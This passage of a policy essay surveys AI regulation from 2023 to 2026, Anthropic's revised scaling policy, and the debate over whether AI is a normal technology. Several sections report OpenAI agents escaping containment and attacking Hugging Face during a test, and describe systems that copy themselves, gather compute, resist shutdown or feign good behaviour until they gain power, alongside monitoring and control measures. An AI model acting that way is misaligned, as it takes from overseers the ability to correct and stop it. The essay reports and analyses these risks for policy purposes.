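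President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The decision can hardly have been based on new evidence about AI, because the new administration had had no time to collect any. It also meant that companies no longer had to send the government their results, which had been a source of evidence. Executive orders are much faster to issue than laws are to pass, but a new president can revoke them just as quickly.

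In another order, in December 2025, the administration told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York had meanwhile passed their frontier laws, so the rules became stricter in some states while the federal government tried to limit state regulation.

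The administration's position shifted in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model extremely good at finding software flaws, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a newsletter article, traces the next AI executive order to this announcement. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

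Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The draft had invited companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies reportedly worried that the longer period would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments for testing. According to the newspaper, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, and OpenAI supported it.

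The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the following arrangement, and gave officials 60 days to prepare it:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
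4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Developers can decline to take part. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

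Even so, the order contains a real capability trigger. Officials set a threshold based on what a model can do, which is a better measure of danger than training compute. But crossing the threshold leads only to an invitation. The threshold also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not cross it if the model was bad at hacking. And because the 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, a company that kept a model entirely to itself would have no date to count from.

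Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the president's admission that AI was a threat, but said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reported. That slightly understates the order's effect. In the following months, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and the government asked Anthropic to restrict two models. Companies that sell to the government and depend on its goodwill have reason to agree to voluntary requests. But the public can't see the classified tests, so it can't tell when the government should have made a request and didn't.

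### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

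Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer has this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, identify these main changes:

- Anthropic divides its safeguards into those it will adopt whatever its rivals do and those it only recommends to the whole industry.
- Protection against theft by foreign governments has moved from the first group to the second.
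- The next threshold for automated AI research used to be a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, which is a much higher bar.
- Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which people can judge it.

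Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It also promised to try to match any rival that adopts better safeguards at a similar cost.

The company has kept revising the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in large part because of automation. For example, if training compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, models become nine times better trained by Anthropic's measure. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one and become 81 times better trained. The faster growth would already be under way by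 the time anyone measured it.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for giving up the old promise, one of which is that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

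Another is politics. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. In its view, governments have instead moved slowly and prioritized growth and competition. The company wrote that effective government action was proving to be "a long-term project" and wasn't following automatically as models improved or passed thresholds. This is discouraging for anyone who expects governments to tighten the rules once the evidence comes in, because Anthropic had set up its policy partly to supply that evidence.

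The third reason is that one company can't meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that stopped until it had such security might wait years while less careful rivals carried on. Version 3.4 adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to keep it.

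Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it. They think a company that can't meet its own standard has three choices. It can stop and fall behind. It can use an escape clause, which the old policy also had, but then it will be tempted to play down the risk. Or it can admit in advance that it won't stop alone, and publish more about the dangers. They prefer the third. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission would have put such a heavy burden on the company.

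Their criticisms are still serious. A pause would have sent an unmistakable signal, and a report that finds the risk too high will have much less effect if the company goes ahead anyway. Anthropic let people believe its old promise was firmer than it was, so they may trust the new ones less. It also mostly evaluates itself. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for them.

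The old policy made Anthropic build better safeguards against biological misuse than it probably would have otherwise, so the revision doesn't prove that if-then commitments are useless. The company put those safeguards in place in May 2025, while it was still unsure whether the policy required them. The commitments worked when the safeguards were manageable but failed when keeping them might have lost the company its competitive position. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of that risk.

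### Tripwires that models have already crossed

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short essay posted online, reaches the harsher conclusion that companies should pause AI development until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have adopted them. It asks readers to imagine the tripwires that a careful person would have written in 2020. That person might have called for a pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share their values, if one broke out of confinement in a simple experiment, or if models started to act as agents. Models have since done all or nearly all of this.

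The argument shows well how people get used to new abilities. Each one looks like a small step from the last, and people don't compare it with what would have alarmed them years earlier. But someone who picks the tripwires afterwards can choose only those that models have crossed. People in 2020 might also have been wrong about which abilities were dangerous. Millions of people now use AI agents to write code, and the benefits have been large. If experience shows that a tripwire was too cautious, a government should be able to move it.

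Karnofsky's six tripwires are a fairer test because he published them in 2024. One was a model that could dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws, and models appear to have crossed it by the summer of 2026. Mythos Preview was so good at finding flaws that Anthropic held it back, and Britain's AI Security Institute later found that two OpenAI systems could beat the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin reports.

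Safeguards did follow, but the if-then commitments did little to bring them about. Cyberattacks had never been a formal risk category in Anthropic's policy, and version 3 removed even the references to them. Karnofsky, who by then worked for Anthropic, led that revision. About two months later, the company withheld a model because of its skill at hacking. This was a good decision, but the company made it outside the framework meant to govern such decisions.

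### The record so far

| Case | Signal | Response | Time between | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rules agreed December 2023; enforceable August 2026 | 12 months to agree, 44 to enforce | Stricter |
| US, reporting order | ChatGPT and its successors | Order of October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 11 months | Stricter, then looser |
| UK, frontier models | Government's own promise, July 2024 | Inspection powers proposed October 2026; no act yet | 27 months to the proposal | No change in law |
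| Anthropic, biological misuse | Tests could no longer rule out the danger | Stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Little or none | Stricter |
| Anthropic, promise to stop | Higher safeguards looked unattainable alone | Promise dropped, February 2026 | 29 months after it was made | Looser |
| EU, high-risk uses | Standards missed their April 2025 deadline | Duties postponed, July 2026 | 15 months | Looser |
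| EU, sexual deepfakes | Visible abuse | Two bans, in force December 2026 | Under 8 months from bill to adoption | Stricter |
| US, screening order | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Voluntary access, June 2026 | 2 months | Slightly stricter |
| EU, safety incidents | Attacks by AI agents, summer 2026 | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by November | A few months | Stricter in practice |

Rules have tightened more often than they have loosened, but the quickest responses were mostly voluntary or used existing powers. The US screening order took about two months but binds no company, while the EU's binding rules for general-purpose models took years. The bans on sexual deepfakes were quick and binding, helped by a bill that had to pass before August.

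### Why rules tightened or loosened

None of the three loosenings in the table followed evidence that AI was safer. A new president revoked the reporting order, missing standards delayed the high-risk duties, and Anthropic gave up its promise while still saying it couldn't show the risk was low. Some of the changes may still reflect sound learning. A government that started strict should relax its rules if the danger turns out to be small, as NIH did with genetic engineering. The screening order applied the same principle in the other direction, tightening rules on the one danger for which strong new evidence had appeared. Anthropic also learned how hard its thresholds were to measure.

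The best evidence of lobbying is that the review period shrank by two thirds in the 12 days between the cancelled signing and the signed order. The reports rely partly on unnamed sources, and OpenAI was on the other side, so the industry was not united against the government. The companies that objected were fighting a voluntary 90-day review, and they would presumably fight a binding rule harder.

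Rivalry explains well why so many of the measures are weak or optional. Reynolds says openly that Britain can't act alone, and Anthropic makes nearly the same argument about companies. Rivalry explains less about when the measures came, because the United States and China were competing just as hard when Trump ignored the danger from frontier models as when he signed an order about it. The EU also kept its rules for general-purpose models although no other large economy had anything as strict. According to Uuk's newsletter, EU leaders now hope that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a global agreement easier.

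Nearly every tightening followed something that people outside the field could see: a popular chatbot, a model too dangerous to release, fake sexual images, or an attack on a real company. The British committee opened its inquiry after whistleblowers spoke out. None of the governments changed its rules because a model had passed a threshold officials had set in advance. The EU's compute threshold does automatically impose stricter duties on each model that passes it, but when many models were about to pass it, governments mainly discussed whether to raise it.

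Events seem to best explain when governments act, while rivalry and lobbying explain more about how far they go. Nobody can separate these causes with much confidence, because the nine cases overlap and the same few events set off several of them. Mythos Preview is also hard to classify as either an event or a measured capability, because people were alarmed by an ability that Anthropic had found through testing.

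But the public learned of that ability only because Anthropic chose to announce it. If a company had found the same thing and kept quiet, the US government would have had no event to respond to, and since January 2025 companies have had no general duty to report such findings to it.

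## The critics' case that AI is new in kind

Governments often tighten rules only after something alarms the public. Critics of light regulation think waiting that long will fail with AI, because AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make late rules useless.

The critics usually argue that AI is new in kind and that a new kind of technology needs its own law. Lawyers were already debating the second claim in the 1990s, when the new technology was the internet.

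### The law of the horse

At a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace, the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the field was not a distinct subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled a law school dean who was proud of not offering a course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student will understand those cases better after studying contracts and injuries in general than after a course on horses. Easterbrook thought the same was true of the internet. He also warned that legislators are most likely to make mistakes when a technology is changing quickly.

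Much of AI policy fits this view. If an employer's software rejects people because of their race, discrimination law already applies, and someone who uses a chatbot to cheat pensioners commits fraud. Britain relies on existing laws and regulators for much the same reason.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the internet could teach lawyers something general about regulation. Law, social norms, prices and physical surroundings all limit what people do, and online, software takes the place of physical surroundings. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is fairly easy to enforce in a shop. A website owner in the 1990s couldn't see who was visiting, so the same ban achieved little online unless somebody changed the software.

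Lessig's reply suggests asking whether an existing law depends on a fact that AI changes. Bans on biological weapons, for example, have worked partly because few people could make such weapons. An AI model that coached amateurs in making them would weaken the bans, even if the text of the law stayed the same.

A legislature could respond by putting duties on AI developers, or it could pass a law that never mentions AI and requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. So someone who shows that AI is new in kind still has to show that rules for AI would work better than rules for something else. A technology can also deserve its own law without being new in kind, as medicines and aircraft do.

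In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts the first claim but is much less sure of the second. Earlier tools helped people think, but AI does some of the thinking itself, so comparisons with electricity may be no guide to what comes next. Yet oliviahelens suspects that people who make those comparisons may still be right about policy, because slowing down could weaken a country's defences while its adversaries improved their means of attack.

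### Generality

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, argues that general-purpose AI can enter a profession without passing through the institutions that regulators watch. A hospital that buys software to detect sepsis has to choose a product, connect it to its records and train its staff, and managers and regulators can intervene at every stage. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to open a browser. The paper cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Neither figure measures how much these people relied on the answers, but both support the group's argument.

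AI's range also makes its dangers hard to list in advance. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have been ordinary so far, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he concludes that AI is not a normal technology, largely because its new abilities surprise even the companies that build it. If he is right, a law that regulates AI one use at a time will always have gaps, like the one for general-purpose models in the first draft of the EU's AI Act.

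The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an ability is harmful usually depends on things the developer can't see. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might use AI to read the employee's social media posts and draft a friendly email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for a fraud or a sales campaign. A rule that made developers prevent all such misuse would either block a lot of honest work or fail to stop the criminal. They would rather improve email filters, browsers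 and staff training, which also work against criminals who don't use AI.

Sector regulators can be effective, too. The American authorities that oversaw self-driving cars took a light approach, but they could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, also considers it feasible to regulate how people use AI, and notes that this is already under way. Koonin treats the worldwide development of ever more capable systems as a separate problem, which traditional regulation is much less able to control.

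This reply is convincing for dangers that arise when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. It is weaker for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, before the more powerful of the two models had any users. No regulator of hospitals or cars was responsible for preventing that attack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for rules that require developers to be transparent. AI's generality is therefore a good argument for adding some duties on developers, but not for giving up rules based on how AI is used.

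### Speed

Earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use. AI leaves much less time, and Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think a government needs years just to build the expertise and institutions to regulate transformative AI. If they are right, a government that starts only when such AI arrives will still be building them during the most dangerous years.

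Narayanan and Kapoor reply that fast progress in the laboratory doesn't mean fast effects outside it. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

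Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't want to protect every such delay, and ask how regulators could make trials faster. They also want governments to give much more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

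If they are right, governments have years to respond to job losses or to bad decisions by automated systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concede that attackers can misuse AI to cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. Their argument about misuse relies on defenders having the same tools. For years, automated programs that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, yet they became mainly a means of defence because software makers used them too. The change was painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

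The AI Futures Project also objects that the most cautious users don't determine how fast AI spreads. It expects the most important early users to be AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. *AI as Normal Technology* deliberately leaves out military AI, so the slow-adoption argument doesn't cover military use.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and said the adoption rate was something to keep watching. In December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky reported in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, faster than operators could guard against the risks. Their report is evidence against the slow-adoption view in the kind of work where that view was supposed to hold best.

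### Resistance to correction

Unlike a faulty car, a future AI system might try to avoid a recall. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Such a system might spread widely and still be harmless, but a dangerous one that got loose could be extraordinarily difficult to stop. A RAND report that Barnett cites examined shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

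Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give a system that much power before it had done well in less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. They also list many ways to control a system that nobody fully trusts, such as limiting its access, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well only until it has gained power, as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect such deception.

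The AI Futures Project thinks these controls would work for a while and then fail. It compares them with the precautions that protect a company from ordinary hackers. An intelligence agency needs those precautions too, but it also has to make sure its own employees aren't spying for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means training a system so that its behaviour matches what people intend.

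In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often fail to detect misalignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that no current system should have autonomous control over critical infrastructure or other critical systems. They still disagree about whether other controls will keep working once AI surpasses people.

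The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents escaped before anybody had decided to trust them with important work, but they did fairly little damage. The advantage of looking inside a system also seems to be shrinking, since Britain's AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would hardly delay it, because AI companies face little regulation and immediately use their own latest models.

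Governments could run out of time even if AI progressed smoothly. Suppose a danger doubles at regular intervals, and officials notice it when it has reached 1 percent of its full size. It will reach 20 percent after a little over four more doublings. That takes more than four years if the danger doubles every year, which is enough time to pass most laws, but only about four months if it doubles every month.

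Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that AI is close to it. AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and most tests of its research ability use such tasks. They see a growing gap between this work and open-ended research, which requires deciding what is worth studying and whether a result means anything. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

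Even if AI took over much of the research, the remaining human work would limit how fast it went. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 3.3 times as fast. At 95 percent, it would go 20 times as fast. This helps explain why the two camps expect very different futures even though they agree in the joint essay that partial automation won't speed up research dramatically. The AI Futures Project expects the human share to fall to zero, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on real-world experience, which faster research can't replace.

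But even a 3.3-fold increase would be a serious problem for a government that plans to wait. A harm that would otherwise have built up evenly over ten years would build up in three if it kept pace with the research. If stricter rules took two years to bring in, q, the share of the harm that happens before they take effect, would rise from 0.20 to 0.67. So a government could be too late even if the sceptics are right that full recursive self-improvement is a long way off.

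Both camps say a rapid increase in capabilities would be especially dangerous if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, particularly if recursive self-improvement happens.

### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the same institute as Barnett, make the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't make superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, safe by learning from its failures, as they do when an aircraft crashes. Researchers can practise only on weaker systems that can't kill everyone, and their methods then have to work the first time on a system that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

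On this view, the usual inquiry and stricter law could not follow an AI disaster, because nobody would survive it.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound way to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, and think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

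The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Many people also dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative in early 2020. The group is right that uncertainty about a danger is not evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the two-period example, whose 5 percent chance of danger is only an illustration. But a government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to wait.

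A better answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers may get many tries before the one that matters. They release new models every few months, and a safety method that will later fail badly may first fail in a small way, as OpenAI's containment did. These small failures only help if they resemble the large one. There would be no small failure to learn from if a system behaved well because it was still too weak to get away with misbehaving.

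Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but says it is crucial that they understand the existential one. That is a sensible way to divide their time, but it doesn't settle how long a government can leave frontier models lightly regulated.

### Losing the power to tighten

The arguments so far assume that a government could still impose stricter rules if it decided to. Barnett's August 2026 paper examines whether it will still be able to. According to the paper, governments that one day wanted to stop or strictly control the development of more capable AI would need to ban training runs above a certain size, move AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check that rivals were doing the same.

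Barnett identifies 15 ways this could become much harder or impossible. Five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. The table lists some of the main ones.

| What could happen | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread to more owners than governments can track | Difficult |
| Better algorithms let people train dangerous models on a few chips | Almost impossible |
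| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Somebody publishes or steals the parameters of such a model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Rival states refuse inspections | Reversible |

Control over chips looks possible today because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and large data centres hold most of the computing power. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could not watch every place where someone might train one. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that they can use an existing model to produce a cheaper one with similar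 abilities, or adapt a finished model, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain it.

An open-weight release could remove the government's control much faster. Developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips are enough to run it. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a dangerous model of that size became public, every government would have to monitor everyone with a small cluster of chips.

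Barnett thinks it could be too late even if the company never released the model. While training a model, developers keep many copies of it spread over many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. If the model could also do AI research, restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective. Governments would get no clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can predict exactly, before training, what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to take fairly cheap steps now, such as tracking chips, so they can still stop development later.

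Supporters of light rules use option value as a reason to wait. Barnett argues that some of a government's options will disappear while it waits.

Kapoor and Narayanan start from similar facts and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The basic methods for building AI are widely known, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore gain a few months, and governments would have to keep adding more, such as approval for each new model or limits on where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later ended these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan would use the time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and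 the screening of DNA orders, because a defence that relies on restricting models could collapse after a single technical advance.

The comparison with encryption shows that governments can exaggerate the danger of a technology and that software spreads despite controls. But encryption mainly protected people, and nobody could use it to make a weapon. Building resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in it, and a hospital can't replace its old computer systems in the few months before an open-weight model catches up with the leading models.

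The argument in *The Closing Window* is narrower than its title suggests, because Barnett says comprehensive monitoring of training may not be relevant to rules that rely mainly on liability or reports from companies. A government that planned to add only such rules could let chips spread and still add the rules later. But it would lose the stricter options, which it would want if the danger turned out to be severe.

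### What would settle the dispute

In the two-period example, whether AI is new in kind matters only if it changes the numbers. CFCs had a high q even though they were an old technology, and q can be low for a completely new technology if its harms build up slowly.

| Argument | Effect in the two-period example | Fact that would divide the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Raises q for dangers that no existing regulator covers | How many serious AI incidents fall outside every regulator's job |
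| Speed | Raises q for misuse, much less for harms that need wide adoption | How fast people hand over consequential work to AI |
| Resistance to correction | Raises q, because a new rule may not stop the harm | Whether today's controls still work on more capable models |
| Faster AI research | Raises q by shortening the time in which the harm builds up | Whether AI can do open-ended research |
| No second try | Raises H, the size of the harm; q is 1 if the catastrophe is the first proof of danger | Whether small failures come first and resemble the large one |
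| Loss of the power to tighten | Adds a chance that q is 1 | How cheaply people can train and run a dangerous model |

The last two effects can outweigh everything else. If a government could learn that AI was dangerous only from the catastrophe itself, starting with light rules would be better only if the chance that AI is dangerous were below about 2 percent. If it instead expected to act in time to prevent 90 percent of the harm, q would be 0.10, below the stricter limit of 0.20. But a one-in-nine chance of losing the power to act would raise q to that limit, and a 4 percent chance each year of losing that power would do so within three years.

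The argument from generality raises q the least, although it is probably the most common argument for a separate AI law. A legislator could accept it and still reasonably wait to regulate many uses of AI. The arguments about self-improvement and losing the power to tighten rules give much stronger reasons for acting early, but they apply mainly to frontier models and the chips that train them.

The joint essay makes some of the disagreement testable. Both camps think AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they describe as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. If companies develop and deploy it within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In November 2025 the three forecasters on the other side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and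 2035. A government can't wait for the result of this test, though, because by then it would already need the stricter rules.

Tests of open-ended research should give an earlier sign, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models. If expert reviewers began to accept the papers, the main reason for doubting recursive self-improvement would be much weaker. The record so far is a reason to watch closely. The joint essay predicted that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but AI solved a major open problem in mathematics in September 2026. The proof came sooner than either camp had expected, though it doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because a proof is far easier to check than most research.

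Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. People can check this prediction every year, and by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had become roughly as good as professional forecasters. The prediction will have held up well if they stay at that level, but if they become clearly better, it will be harder to argue that human ability is close to the limit in other fields where nobody has measured it.

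## What separate treatment for AI would involve

Critics who want separate rules for AI can now cite draft laws. The main ones date from the last four months of 2026, and none has passed.

On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The legislature will consider both in a session that begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

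Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced long odds. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

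Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a white paper from 8 December, is a company's advice to governments and has no legal force.

The table lists the critics' main proposals, from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | Who decides | What a developer must show | If it fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation (AB 1) | The developer, with evaluators from the state watching | An assessment of catastrophic risk before internal use and before release | Penalties, and possibly an emergency order |
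| Power to halt a model (AB 1) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing in advance; the state has to act | The state can suspend training, use or release |
| Limits on compute for AI research (SB 27) | The legislature, then the Office of Emergency Services | That its research stayed within the limits | Court orders and daily fines |
| Licence (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after its pause) | A new federal department | That the model meets the department's safety rules | It may not deploy the model |
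| Pause (same bill) | Congress starts it; it ends once the department has rules in place | Nothing would exempt it | Closure of the company; up to 20 years in prison |
| Ban on superintelligence (same bill) | Congress, with the department enforcing it | Nothing would exempt it | The same penalties, and destruction of the system |
| International agreement (none in force) | Member governments | That its chips and training runs stay within agreed limits | National penalties; export controls against countries that stay out |

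### Who has to prove what

Light rules allow a company to release a model unless the state can show that it is dangerous, while licensing requires the company to show that it is safe first. The two systems usually lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but with frontier models it often isn't, as Anthropic found when it tested for biological risks. Light rules would let a model with unclear results go on sale, whereas a licensing authority would hold it back until there was more evidence.

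Each system leads to a different kind of mistake. In the two-period example, delay gives up a benefit of 10 but prevents a harm of 1,000 if the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 1 percent. If the state must prove that danger is more likely than not, a model with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous goes ahead, and the public accepts an expected loss of 200 for a gain of 10. If a company must instead prove that the chance is below 0.1 percent to get a licence, a model with a 0.5 percent chance stays off the market, and the public gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

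The first mistake is much worse only because the harm is so large. If the harm were 20 instead of 1,000, the dividing line would be 50 percent, and it would be right to make the state prove its case. A government could therefore reasonably require frontier developers to prove their systems are safe without requiring the same of a company that sells hiring software.

Under AB 1, the developer has to produce the evidence, but the state has to decide that the evidence is bad enough to stop the model. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of light rules, that companies hold most of the evidence. However, an unclear result would still usually favour release.

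### Evaluators inside the companies

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53, California's existing frontier law. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports both bills, notes in his close reading of them, *RTFB*, that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). This would cover laboratories with large investors but no sales, which can avoid the strictest duties under SB 53's revenue test.

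These large developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. All frontier developers would also have to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

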